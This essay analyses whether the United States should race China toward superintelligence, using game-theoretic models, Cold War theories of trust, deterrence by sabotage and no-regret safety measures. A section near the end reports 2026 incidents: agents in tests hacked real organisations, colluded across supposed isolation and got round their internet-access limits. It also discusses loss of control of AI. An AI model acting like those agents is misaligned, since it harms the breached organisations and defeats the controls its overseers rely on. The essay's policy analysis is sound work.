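In a race, the United States would have to avoid a war with China. If China understood that the United States was about to gain the power to disarm it, it would have reason to steal the technology or attack the AI project. Good American security would make theft harder, which might make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to escape this danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, which they think would be almost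 impossible at the necessary scale. Or China might expect to win and have no reason to attack, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spend on safety.

The project would also have to keep control of the system it built. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in ability, because other states could otherwise catch up or intervene. A rapid jump would also give safety researchers the least time to adapt their methods, and a system able to defeat the world's armies is the worst one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes AI could give a state a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely than someone who doesn't, but they don't estimate its probability.

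Even if the AI system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans that the United States would have over China, and they could use it to stage a coup. This objection is awkward for people who want to race in order to protect democracy. Aschenbrenner hopes that American checks and balances would hold, but they are less likely to hold in a secret emergency programme.

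Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

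The United States does best here by matching what China does. If *q* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent, so the United States would need little confidence that China will hold back. In the better-known *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This game would become a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, and each country would then race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

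If China sincerely fears what it would be building, it would see little value in racing while the United States holds back. If its stated concern is only instrumental and it is confident of controlling the result, it might see a lot of value in doing so. Katzke and Futerman assume that states act mainly to survive, not to expand, and say that advocates of racing assume this too. Aschenbrenner does describe the United States this way, but he fears that authoritarian states would use superintelligence for conquest. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore shows that two security-seeking states should not race, but it does not show that China is such a state.

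The low threshold of 11 percent also depends on how bad it would be to hold back while China races. If that outcome scores −100 instead of 0, because it means permanent subjugation, restraint is better only if *q* is above about 93 percent. But if a race between both countries also scores −100, because it ends in war or loss of control, restraint is better at any *q* above zero. The two camps disagree mostly about how these outcomes compare. Racers think losing would be far worse than a dangerous race, while Katzke and Futerman think the race itself is likely to be ruinous. Their disagreement is at least as much about the technology and war as about Beijing.

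Some critics doubt that winning the AI race would let a country dominate its rivals. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. If AI brings power without the ability to dominate, a race could leave two better-armed rivals in a nuclear standoff. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Nobody has tested these arguments, and they don't depend on how seriously China takes AI risk.

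### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the account of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in this account. They add that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed sales of H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

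This evidence counts against the claim that China will pursue superintelligence whatever Washington does, but we can infer little from it about whether China takes catastrophic risk seriously. Mateusz interprets Chinese policy as focused mainly on specific uses of AI, and a government could prefer those simply because they make money.

Current Chinese restraint does not refute Aschenbrenner's argument, because he never said that China was racing in 2024. He predicted that it would start once AI became impressive enough for the Communist Party to "wake up" to it, and that it could then catch up by building faster and stealing American research. That prediction is hard to refute with any evidence, which is a good reason not to be very confident in it. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could also be self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that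 a race is under way.

Their triple risk is losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. Most of this overlaps with *The Manhattan Trap*, but their objections to Aschenbrenner's plan are more specific. They ask how the United States would reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and how it would then get Beijing to accept its safety rules, or overthrow the regime, without unacceptable losses. They also point out that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly controlled.

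Aschenbrenner concedes much of the danger. He expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike and thinks a narrow American victory would probably be pyrrhic, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as the only approach that has been shown to work. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. This is a fair precedent for managing weaker states, but it is less helpful with China, which has nuclear weapons and could fight back, unless the American lead became so large that those weapons no longer mattered. Whether Washington would use its lead to improve safety depends on American politics, so learning more about Beijing would not settle it.

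### A model of racing without indifference

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race among several teams, none of which is indifferent to disaster. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds advanced AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

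Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that ability matters more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

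They begin with teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

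*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and total enmity, this gives a safety level of one half and therefore a 50 percent chance of disaster. Both teams dread that outcome, but neither can reduce the risk by itself without making the other more likely to win.

If each team knows only its own ability, *x*, a weak team takes more risks to make up for its weakness. Its safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. With two teams (*n* = 2) and total enmity (*e* = 1), this is *x*/2, so a team with an ability of 0.5 takes only a quarter of the possible precautions.

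If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level depends on the gap, *Δ*, between its ability and the runner-up's. To catch a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own to *s* − *Δ*. This isn't worth doing if *s* − *Δ* is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e* without being caught. With total enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader takes 30 percent of the possible precautions. With a gap of 1, it can be completely safe.

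The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, knowing more about ability makes the race more dangerous. Teams without this knowledge act on the average case, in which cutting corners isn't worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front. In the bottom row, public knowledge of ability can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a team a lot. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than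 either public or private knowledge.

The information in the model is about ability, not intentions, so this result is no reason to avoid learning whether Beijing fears catastrophe. It does suggest caution about publicising every sign that China is catching up, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust needed for an agreement.

The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner, since a leader who is far enough ahead can be safe without losing the lead. But the gap is set by a random draw, and teams can't widen it by spending more. If two countries both speed up, they may stay just as close together and become more hostile. The model also leaves out treaties, spying and war, and it gives every team the same level of enmity, which describes real governments poorly.

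The model's most useful lesson for American policy is that shared fear of disaster is not enough to prevent it. In the top row, both teams rate disaster as the worst possible result, yet the chance of it still reaches 42 percent. Halving enmity, meaning how bad each team thinks it would be if the other won safely, lowers that to 23 percent. The argument from Chinese power is about something close to this enmity. Persuading Beijing to fear loss of control would therefore reduce the risk less than Americans might hope if each government remained convinced that the other's victory would ruin it.

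### Which race arguments need a confident reading of Beijing?

Two of the arguments depend on confident predictions about Beijing's behavior. Anyone who wants to race because China would be careless has to be fairly sure of that, or at least that China would be more careless than American companies competing at full speed. Anyone who says that China will build superintelligence whatever Washington does has to be confident about how Beijing would respond to an offer of mutual limits. That confidence is especially hard to justify because the United States has never made such an offer. This second argument also does the most to make talks look pointless.

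The argument from Chinese power doesn't depend on how seriously Beijing takes AI risk. It does depend on how a dominant China would treat other countries, but officials can base that judgement on decades of Chinese conduct. The argument supports seeking a lead over China, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. To justify maximum speed, supporters also have to show that the extra speed reduces the chance of Chinese dominance enough to outweigh the extra risk of catastrophe.

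The argument that cheating would be too easy can also be made without assuming anything about China's motives. It applies whether or not the two governments fear a catastrophe, and its strength depends on how soon each could detect a secret project and how much the cheater could gain before then. The argument that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety depends mainly on whether Washington would use the time that way. An official who is unsure how seriously Beijing takes the risk can accept both arguments and conclude that the United States should stay ahead and refuse to rely on China's word. She would need to be much more confident about China's views to reject mutual limits that the United States could verify.

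## What does it cost to misread China as hostile, or as cooperative?

An American official who misreads China can turn down a deal that Beijing would have kept, or accept one that Beijing will break. Political scientists studied both mistakes during the Cold War, when Americans disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was arming out of fear or ambition. Their theories are about military power and can't show whether a government fears an AI catastrophe, but they help explain why one mistake is harder to notice than the other.

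### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the *spiral model*, each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and provoke more of the same. No world government protects countries from each other, so they arm themselves, and most weapons that can protect a country can also threaten its neighbours. Jervis adds that leaders know they mean no harm and wrongly assume that everybody else knows it too. When an opponent arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack, since they think it has no reason to be afraid. The opponent's leaders make the same mistake about them. Europe before 1914 is the usual example.

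In the *deterrence model*, concessions encourage an expansionist opponent and firmness restrains it. The opponent looks for weakness, and after winning a small concession it expects a larger demand to succeed. Supporters of this model tend to cite the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler.

If Washington announces a huge government programme to build data centres for frontier AI, the spiral model predicts that Chinese leaders who had been undecided about racing will see an attempt to dominate them and start their own programme. The deterrence model predicts that they will see they can't overtake the United States cheaply and give up trying. If Washington instead postpones a large training run, Beijing should relax under the spiral model and speed up under the deterrence model. Choosing the wrong model therefore wastes money and also pushes China to develop AI faster.

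Jervis thought that people who argued about these models were mostly disagreeing about a particular opponent's intentions, even when they presented their views as general truths about international politics. He recommended policies that work well if a government has judged its opponent correctly and do tolerable damage if it hasn't, which is very close to the idea of a robust policy. One he suggested was buying weapons that are better for defence than for attack.

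Even if China's leaders want only security, they may not be sincere about reducing AI risk, because they could still think that talk of runaway AI is nonsense.

Charles Glaser's 1992 article, *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, refined the models by separating the question of whether a country is *greedy*, meaning that it wants to expand even when it is safe, from the question of whether it is insecure. A country can be both. Firm American policy would then discourage its greed but make it more afraid, while a softer policy would ease its fear but encourage its greed. This may describe China better than either model does, since China claims Taiwan and also has reason to worry about American power. Against such an opponent, Washington would want measures that protect the United States without threatening China, if it can find any.

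Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) uses game theory to work out what rational governments should conclude from each other's behaviour. Kydd calls a country trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Two trustworthy countries can still end up in conflict, because neither is sure the other is trustworthy. But untrustworthy countries end up in conflict more often, so anyone who sees a conflict should become more suspicious of the countries involved. Kydd concludes that most of the growth in mistrust at the start of the Cold War was justified, because the Soviets were not trustworthy. His work is a reason not to assume that every rivalry is a misunderstanding.

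### How a hostile reading confirms itself

A government has to allow for its own behaviour to interpret an opponent's correctly. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be trustworthy or exploitative, and then sees it racing. She is certain that an exploitative China would race, but thinks a trustworthy one would race only 20 percent of the time because it has nothing to fear from the United States. Her confidence that China is trustworthy falls from 50 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 17 percent.

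But if the United States is also racing, even a trustworthy China might race 90 percent of the time. Her confidence should then have fallen only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 percent. If she now recommends faster American development, China will probably keep racing, and she will count that as further evidence that China can't be trusted.

A mistaken belief that China is cooperative is easier to correct than a mistaken belief that it is hostile. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, American intelligence agencies may notice, and officials will then change their minds. If the United States races, nobody finds out whether China would have held back too.

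The United States and China already have extremely negative views of each other's intentions, according to RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies then used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, and defence companies used it to argue for more military AI. The Defense Department's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

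Those events fit the spiral model, but they also fit the deterrence model, since a country with an ambitious rival should probably spend more. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* takes the spiral view and argues that aggressive American policy risks a conflict and delays any global framework for AI safety. Proving that would require knowing what China would have done if American policy had been milder. Chinese complaints about chip controls don't show which model is right, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both dislike losing access to chips.

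### How much trust does restraint require?

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is an example of an *assurance game*, in which both sides do best by holding back together but neither wants to hold back alone. Here is another, again with invented payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 |
| United States races | United States 3, China 0 | 2 each |

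If *q* is again the probability that China holds back, American restraint is worth 4*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds, which means China must be more than twice as likely to hold back as to race. The threshold is above one-half because the United States loses two points if it wrongly trusts China (getting 0 instead of 2) but only one if it wrongly suspects China (getting 3 instead of 4).

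The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's version of the game, it was only 11 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* presents the game under its other common name, the *stag hunt*, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at 50 percent.

Early warning can also lower the confidence in China that the United States needs to justify restraint, even if nothing about China changes. Suppose the United States can detect Chinese cheating soon enough to recover some of the lost ground, which raises its worst payoff from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 1 + 3*q*, and it beats racing if *q* is above one-half.

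So far, the calculation treats China's choice as fixed. Under the spiral model, a China that would have held back sees the United States racing and races too. Racing is then worth only 2 to the United States whatever China had planned, so restraint is the better choice if 4*q* is greater than 2. Under the deterrence model, American restraint might embolden a rival to make further demands. If that lowers the worst payoff to −2, restraint is worth 6*q* − 2, and an official needs to be much more confident before she recommends it.

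| Assumption | Restraint pays if the chance that China holds back is above |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 67% |
| Early warning of cheating | 50% |
| American racing makes China race | 50% |
| American racing makes China race, and there is early warning | 33% |
| American restraint emboldens a rival | 80% |

China is also less likely to hold back than to want both countries to hold back. Suppose an official is 80 percent sure that China prefers mutual restraint. She thinks that if it does, there is only an 80 percent chance that it will hold back, because it has its own doubts about Washington, and that if it doesn't, it will race. The chance that China holds back is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is just too low to justify restraint in the basic game, so she should still race. If the United States could reassure a China that prefers mutual restraint enough to raise the second figure to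 90 percent, the overall chance would be 72 percent and she should hold back. An official can therefore be right about China's preferences and still misjudge what it will do because she has overlooked its doubts about Washington.

### Does AI make spirals more likely?

In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that spirals depend largely on whether countries can tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. He called the situation doubly dangerous when countries can't tell the two apart and attacking is easier.

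Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, and a data centre looks much the same from the air whether it serves hospitals or the army. Some projects are easier to recognise as defensive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. They do not present this as a way to win the race or to slow it down. But they also propose developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which Chinese officers may not see as purely defensive.

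For AI, the equivalent of Jervis's second test is whether moving first brings an advantage. Governments only have to believe that it does, and Frelinger and Mueller think that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage is what makes the race dangerous. In an earlier RAND model, each country weighs the gains it expects from being first against the dangers it perceives, which include uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back.

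A large advantage from moving first could also tempt countries to fight. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for war, securing the benefits of AGI for oneself and denying them to a rival. A country that only wants security could still attack to deny a rival those benefits, and the rival would find it very hard to believe that the motive was defensive.

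How much each government can see of the other's progress also matters. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, which makes miscalculation more likely. She suggests that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. Faster development would help only if the arrival of AGI were itself unambiguous, and if shortening the period of ambiguity were worth having less time for safety work.

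An exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* shows how confusing that period might be. Participants had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind a Chinese "moonshot" programme's timeline. In the scenario, an American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. They stressed that Washington needed to understand frontier AI at home as well as abroad. If the US government can't assess American companies' claims, it is unlikely to assess a secret Chinese project any better.

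Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that knew how close their rivals were often took more risks. An official would feel safer if she could see that China was keeping to a limit, but less safe if she learned that it was only three weeks behind. Being able to check compliance is therefore more useful for avoiding a spiral than general news about Chinese progress.

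AI looks fairly close to Jervis's doubly dangerous case, but that does not prove that the United States should be more trusting, because the same conditions make either misreading of China more harmful. If moving first brings a large advantage, a defensive step is more likely to frighten China, and holding back while China cheats also does more harm to the United States.

### What RAND's games add

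*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, played only once, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries sabotage each other.

Root then adds three complications: AGI might lead to "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the countries might play repeatedly, or one might strike first. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually deter cheating by threatening to punish it later. That threat is weak if cheating in an early round can win the whole contest.

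The outlook improves when Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for the US and China to cooperate to prevent the spread of dangerous AI.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how shared danger can have this effect. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 5 points for racing alone, 4 if both show restraint, 2 if both race and 0 if it shows restraint while the other races. If any race, by one country or both, also creates a risk of catastrophe that takes two points from each country, racing alone is worth 3, mutual racing 0 and restraint against racing −2, while mutual restraint is still worth 4. Neither country would then want to race if it knew that the other would hold back. Restraint is the better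 choice if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, as in the basic assurance game.

But a government will subtract those two points only if it believes in the danger. If Washington believes in it and Beijing doesn't, China still expects a payoff of 5 for racing alone and will race whatever the United States does. Cooperation of this kind therefore depends on China's seriousness about catastrophic risk, while the sabotage in Root's first game does not.

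RAND researchers have also had people play Breakwater, a game about whether competitors in the AI race would attack each other's AI industries with cyberweapons, military force or other means beyond normal peacetime behaviour. RAND introduced the game in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) to study when players resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

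Breakwater can test how people judge a rival's motives under pressure, which Root's equations take as given. It can't show how likely a real attack is, because the players are not US or Chinese leaders and do not face the consequences. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game is not yet good evidence that either a hostile or a trusting policy works better.

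### Would China sabotage an American bid for dominance?

Root's sabotage equilibrium resembles *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a theory that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to MAIM, states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages nuclear attack. That January, Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, had taken out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer). If MAIM is right, China would not let the United States win outright.

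Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, divides the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each if the earlier ones are true:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
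3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM accurately describes the world. The result would be 15 percent if each guess were ten percentage points lower, and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

China might not be alarmed in time. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, or expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid a dangerous gap. And the United States could expand its computing capacity gradually, which would leave them without a clear red line for deciding when to act. Ambiguity can still deter, however, and China could start with cyberattacks to show how far it was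 prepared to go.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. He would rather rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Delaney is less sceptical of sabotage, since compute is concentrated in a few places and is fairly easy to attack, at least until the United States moves it underground or spreads it out.

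Even if China did not care about catastrophic AI risk and was sure it could control its own systems, it could still sabotage American ones purely because it feared American power. Fear of an American system escaping control would give it another motive. However, MAIM does require Chinese leaders to believe that superintelligence is possible and that the United States might use it against them.

China's concern about risk matters more for what happens after the first attacks. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American data centres, it would also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a joint slowdown. That is plausible if China sincerely wants to reduce risk. If its professed concern were only a means of competing with the United States, it might still accept the limits because it was behind, but it would have more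 reason to keep sabotaging American projects while continuing its own in secret. The United States would probably retaliate if it found out, and the result could be war.

MAIM also complicates measures that seem defensive. Delaney points out that someone who wants MAIM to succeed might keep data centres away from cities and leave American security below the highest level, so that China can see what is happening and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone who wants the United States to race would harden the data centres. If Beijing is counting on sabotage as its last protection, it may see better American security as preparation for a breakout. This is a reason to pair strong security with some other way of reassuring Beijing, but not to leave models unguarded, since thieves other than China would also benefit.

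### Which mistake is harder to undo?

In the basic assurance game, the United States loses twice as many points by wrongly trusting China as by wrongly suspecting it. If American racing makes China race too, the United States loses two points from either mistake. Nobody can reliably say whether domination by China would be worse than a war or an uncontrollable AI system, so it helps to compare how easily the United States could recover from each mistake.

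The United States can reverse a pause for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose it is 12 months ahead, stops, and takes three months to discover that China has carried on. If it can restart at once, it is still nine months ahead, but a lead of only three months would be gone. That loss would be much harder to make up during an intelligence explosion, when a few months of extra work might give China a lead that the United States could never close.

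US officials can formally reverse a hostile policy at any time by offering talks, but they can't uninvent the systems built in the meantime, and Chinese officials who had argued for restraint may have lost their jobs or changed their minds. Some Americans will also have an interest in keeping the policy. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington people can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. Companies that have won contracts or lighter regulation by citing China are unlikely to welcome evidence that it would cooperate.

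The United States can therefore correct misplaced trust more easily while it has a comfortable lead and can detect cheating quickly. Misplaced suspicion becomes harder to correct the longer it lasts. This favours early, small-scale tests of China's willingness to cooperate, before either government thinks that the next model could decide the contest. But Washington would have to be right about the size of its lead. If China were only a few weeks behind, even a short trial could use up the whole lead.

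## Which US safety measures pay off whatever China intends?

The United States can take some safety measures without first finding out whether China will cooperate, because these measures protect Americans from thieves, terrorists and malfunctioning AI systems as well as from Beijing. Supporters call them no-regret measures, but the term doesn't fit a measure that costs too much money or slows American laboratories too much, even if it makes people safer.

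### What a measure has to beat

A no-regret measure has to be better than doing nothing whether China sincerely wants to reduce catastrophic risk or only professes concern to gain an advantage over the US. The measure costs about the same amount of money in both cases, but a month's delay matters far more if China would use it to overtake the US.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the United States loses 1 point for each month its laboratories are delayed if China is sincere, and 4 points if China is a rival. A safety rule prevents accidents worth 5 points in either case. If the rule causes a one-month delay, the United States gains 4 points if China is sincere and 1 point if it is a rival, so the rule pays off whatever China intends. If the delay is two months, the United States gains 3 points if China is sincere but loses 3 if it is a rival, so the rule fails the test. Because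 delay does more harm when China is a rival, an official only has to check that case, where the longest acceptable delay is 5/4, or 1.25 months.

Doing nothing can also cause delay. If there is a 25 percent chance that an accident will shut the laboratories for two months, the expected delay without a safety rule is half a month. A rule that prevents such accidents could therefore delay work by up to half a month and still break even.

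Other researchers use similar labels for different tests. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in the summer of 2026. They are mainly unsure about the technology, particularly whether AI will soon automate AI research, and they want measures that have small downsides or clear benefits even if that doesn't happen. They also want to avoid penalising cautious laboratories and countries, slowing the spread of existing AI, or creating a regulator that someone could misuse. Their list includes tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, which a sincere China might take as an attack, so some of their low-regret measures may fail the test used here. In RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, "no regret" describes investments that would benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises.

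### Accidents that need no opponent

Some AI accidents would happen whatever China does. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists several from ordinary business use. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and hacked other agents inside the same firm. Jackson, a RAND researcher, expects more such accidents, based on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argues that in a complex system whose parts depend tightly on each other, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and some accidents happen however good the safety devices are.

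The leading American laboratories had more serious accidents of their own in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

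These accidents delayed the laboratories' work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

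China did not cause this, and it would have happened even if Beijing had taken catastrophic risk more seriously. The harm was tiny compared with a catastrophe, and agents in a hacking test are more likely to hack something than agents that answer email. But American laboratories still lost weeks of work because they chose to stop, without an order from a regulator. People who oppose safety rules because of the delay they cause should weigh that delay against the weeks lost here.

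### Measures that leave the laboratories alone

Biosecurity has the clearest case of the six measures. A terrorist with a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen would still need the DNA, which companies make to order and post to customers. Under *DNA-synthesis screening*, the company checks who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous sequence. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require screening by amending a biotechnology bill, and they want the White House science office to produce the screening framework that an earlier executive order requested. Their other proposals include larger stockpiles of respirators and an $80 million-a-year early-warning system that would look for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients.

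The evidence that AI helps novices make bioweapons is still weak. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark. They would start building defences anyway because these take longer to prepare than attacks. AI can supply the knowledge that attackers mostly lack, while defenders mostly need factories and equipment.

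None of these measures slows an AI laboratory. Terrorists are a danger whether or not China is sincere, and the early-warning system and stockpiles would also help in a natural pandemic. Screening does less good if a buyer can order the same sequence from a foreign supplier that doesn't check. A sincere China would help close that gap, making screening more valuable, but screening still stops some buyers if China is insincere.

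Defending power grids, hospitals and banks against AI-enabled attack also doesn't slow AI research. Fist and colleagues describe "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort that would give defenders AI security tools and free computing time to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Another project would translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of flaws.

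They think there is little time. By their estimates, AI's cyberattack and defence capabilities double roughly every five months, and Chinese models and *open-weight* models (which anyone can download and run) trail the American frontier by around eight months. Chinese organisations could then widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. A rival government could use such a model against American infrastructure, while one that was sincere about catastrophic risk would not, but still couldn't recall a model that criminals had already downloaded.

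More secure software might also save American companies from restrictions on their products. Fist and colleagues suggest that the US government might not have restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable if important code had been secure and experts had been able to patch new flaws quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes for defenders, but Patchlight would be much more ambitious. Its main cost is money, but a tool that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, so defenders need to have it first.

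### Measures inside the laboratories

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Laboratories can protect weights by limiting who has access, monitoring the software that handles them, dividing secrets between teams and guarding the buildings. Fist and colleagues want a classified White House order under which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA would help companies track foreign spies and feed them false information.

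If China is a rival, better protection of model weights stops it from wiping out the American lead in one theft. If China is sincere, criminals and other governments still want the weights, and Beijing also has reasons to want them to fail. Fist and colleagues include AI agents among the possible thieves, which seems less far-fetched after July. The United States has a lot to do to improve protection. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* praises Trump's AI policy but warns that the country is not prepared to stop dangerous AI capabilities from reaching its adversaries.

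Security costs money and slows research when it keeps colleagues from seeing each other's work. Securing model weights also doesn't prevent *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that countering Chinese distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The most extreme security measures could also alarm China if it was counting on sabotage as its last defence.

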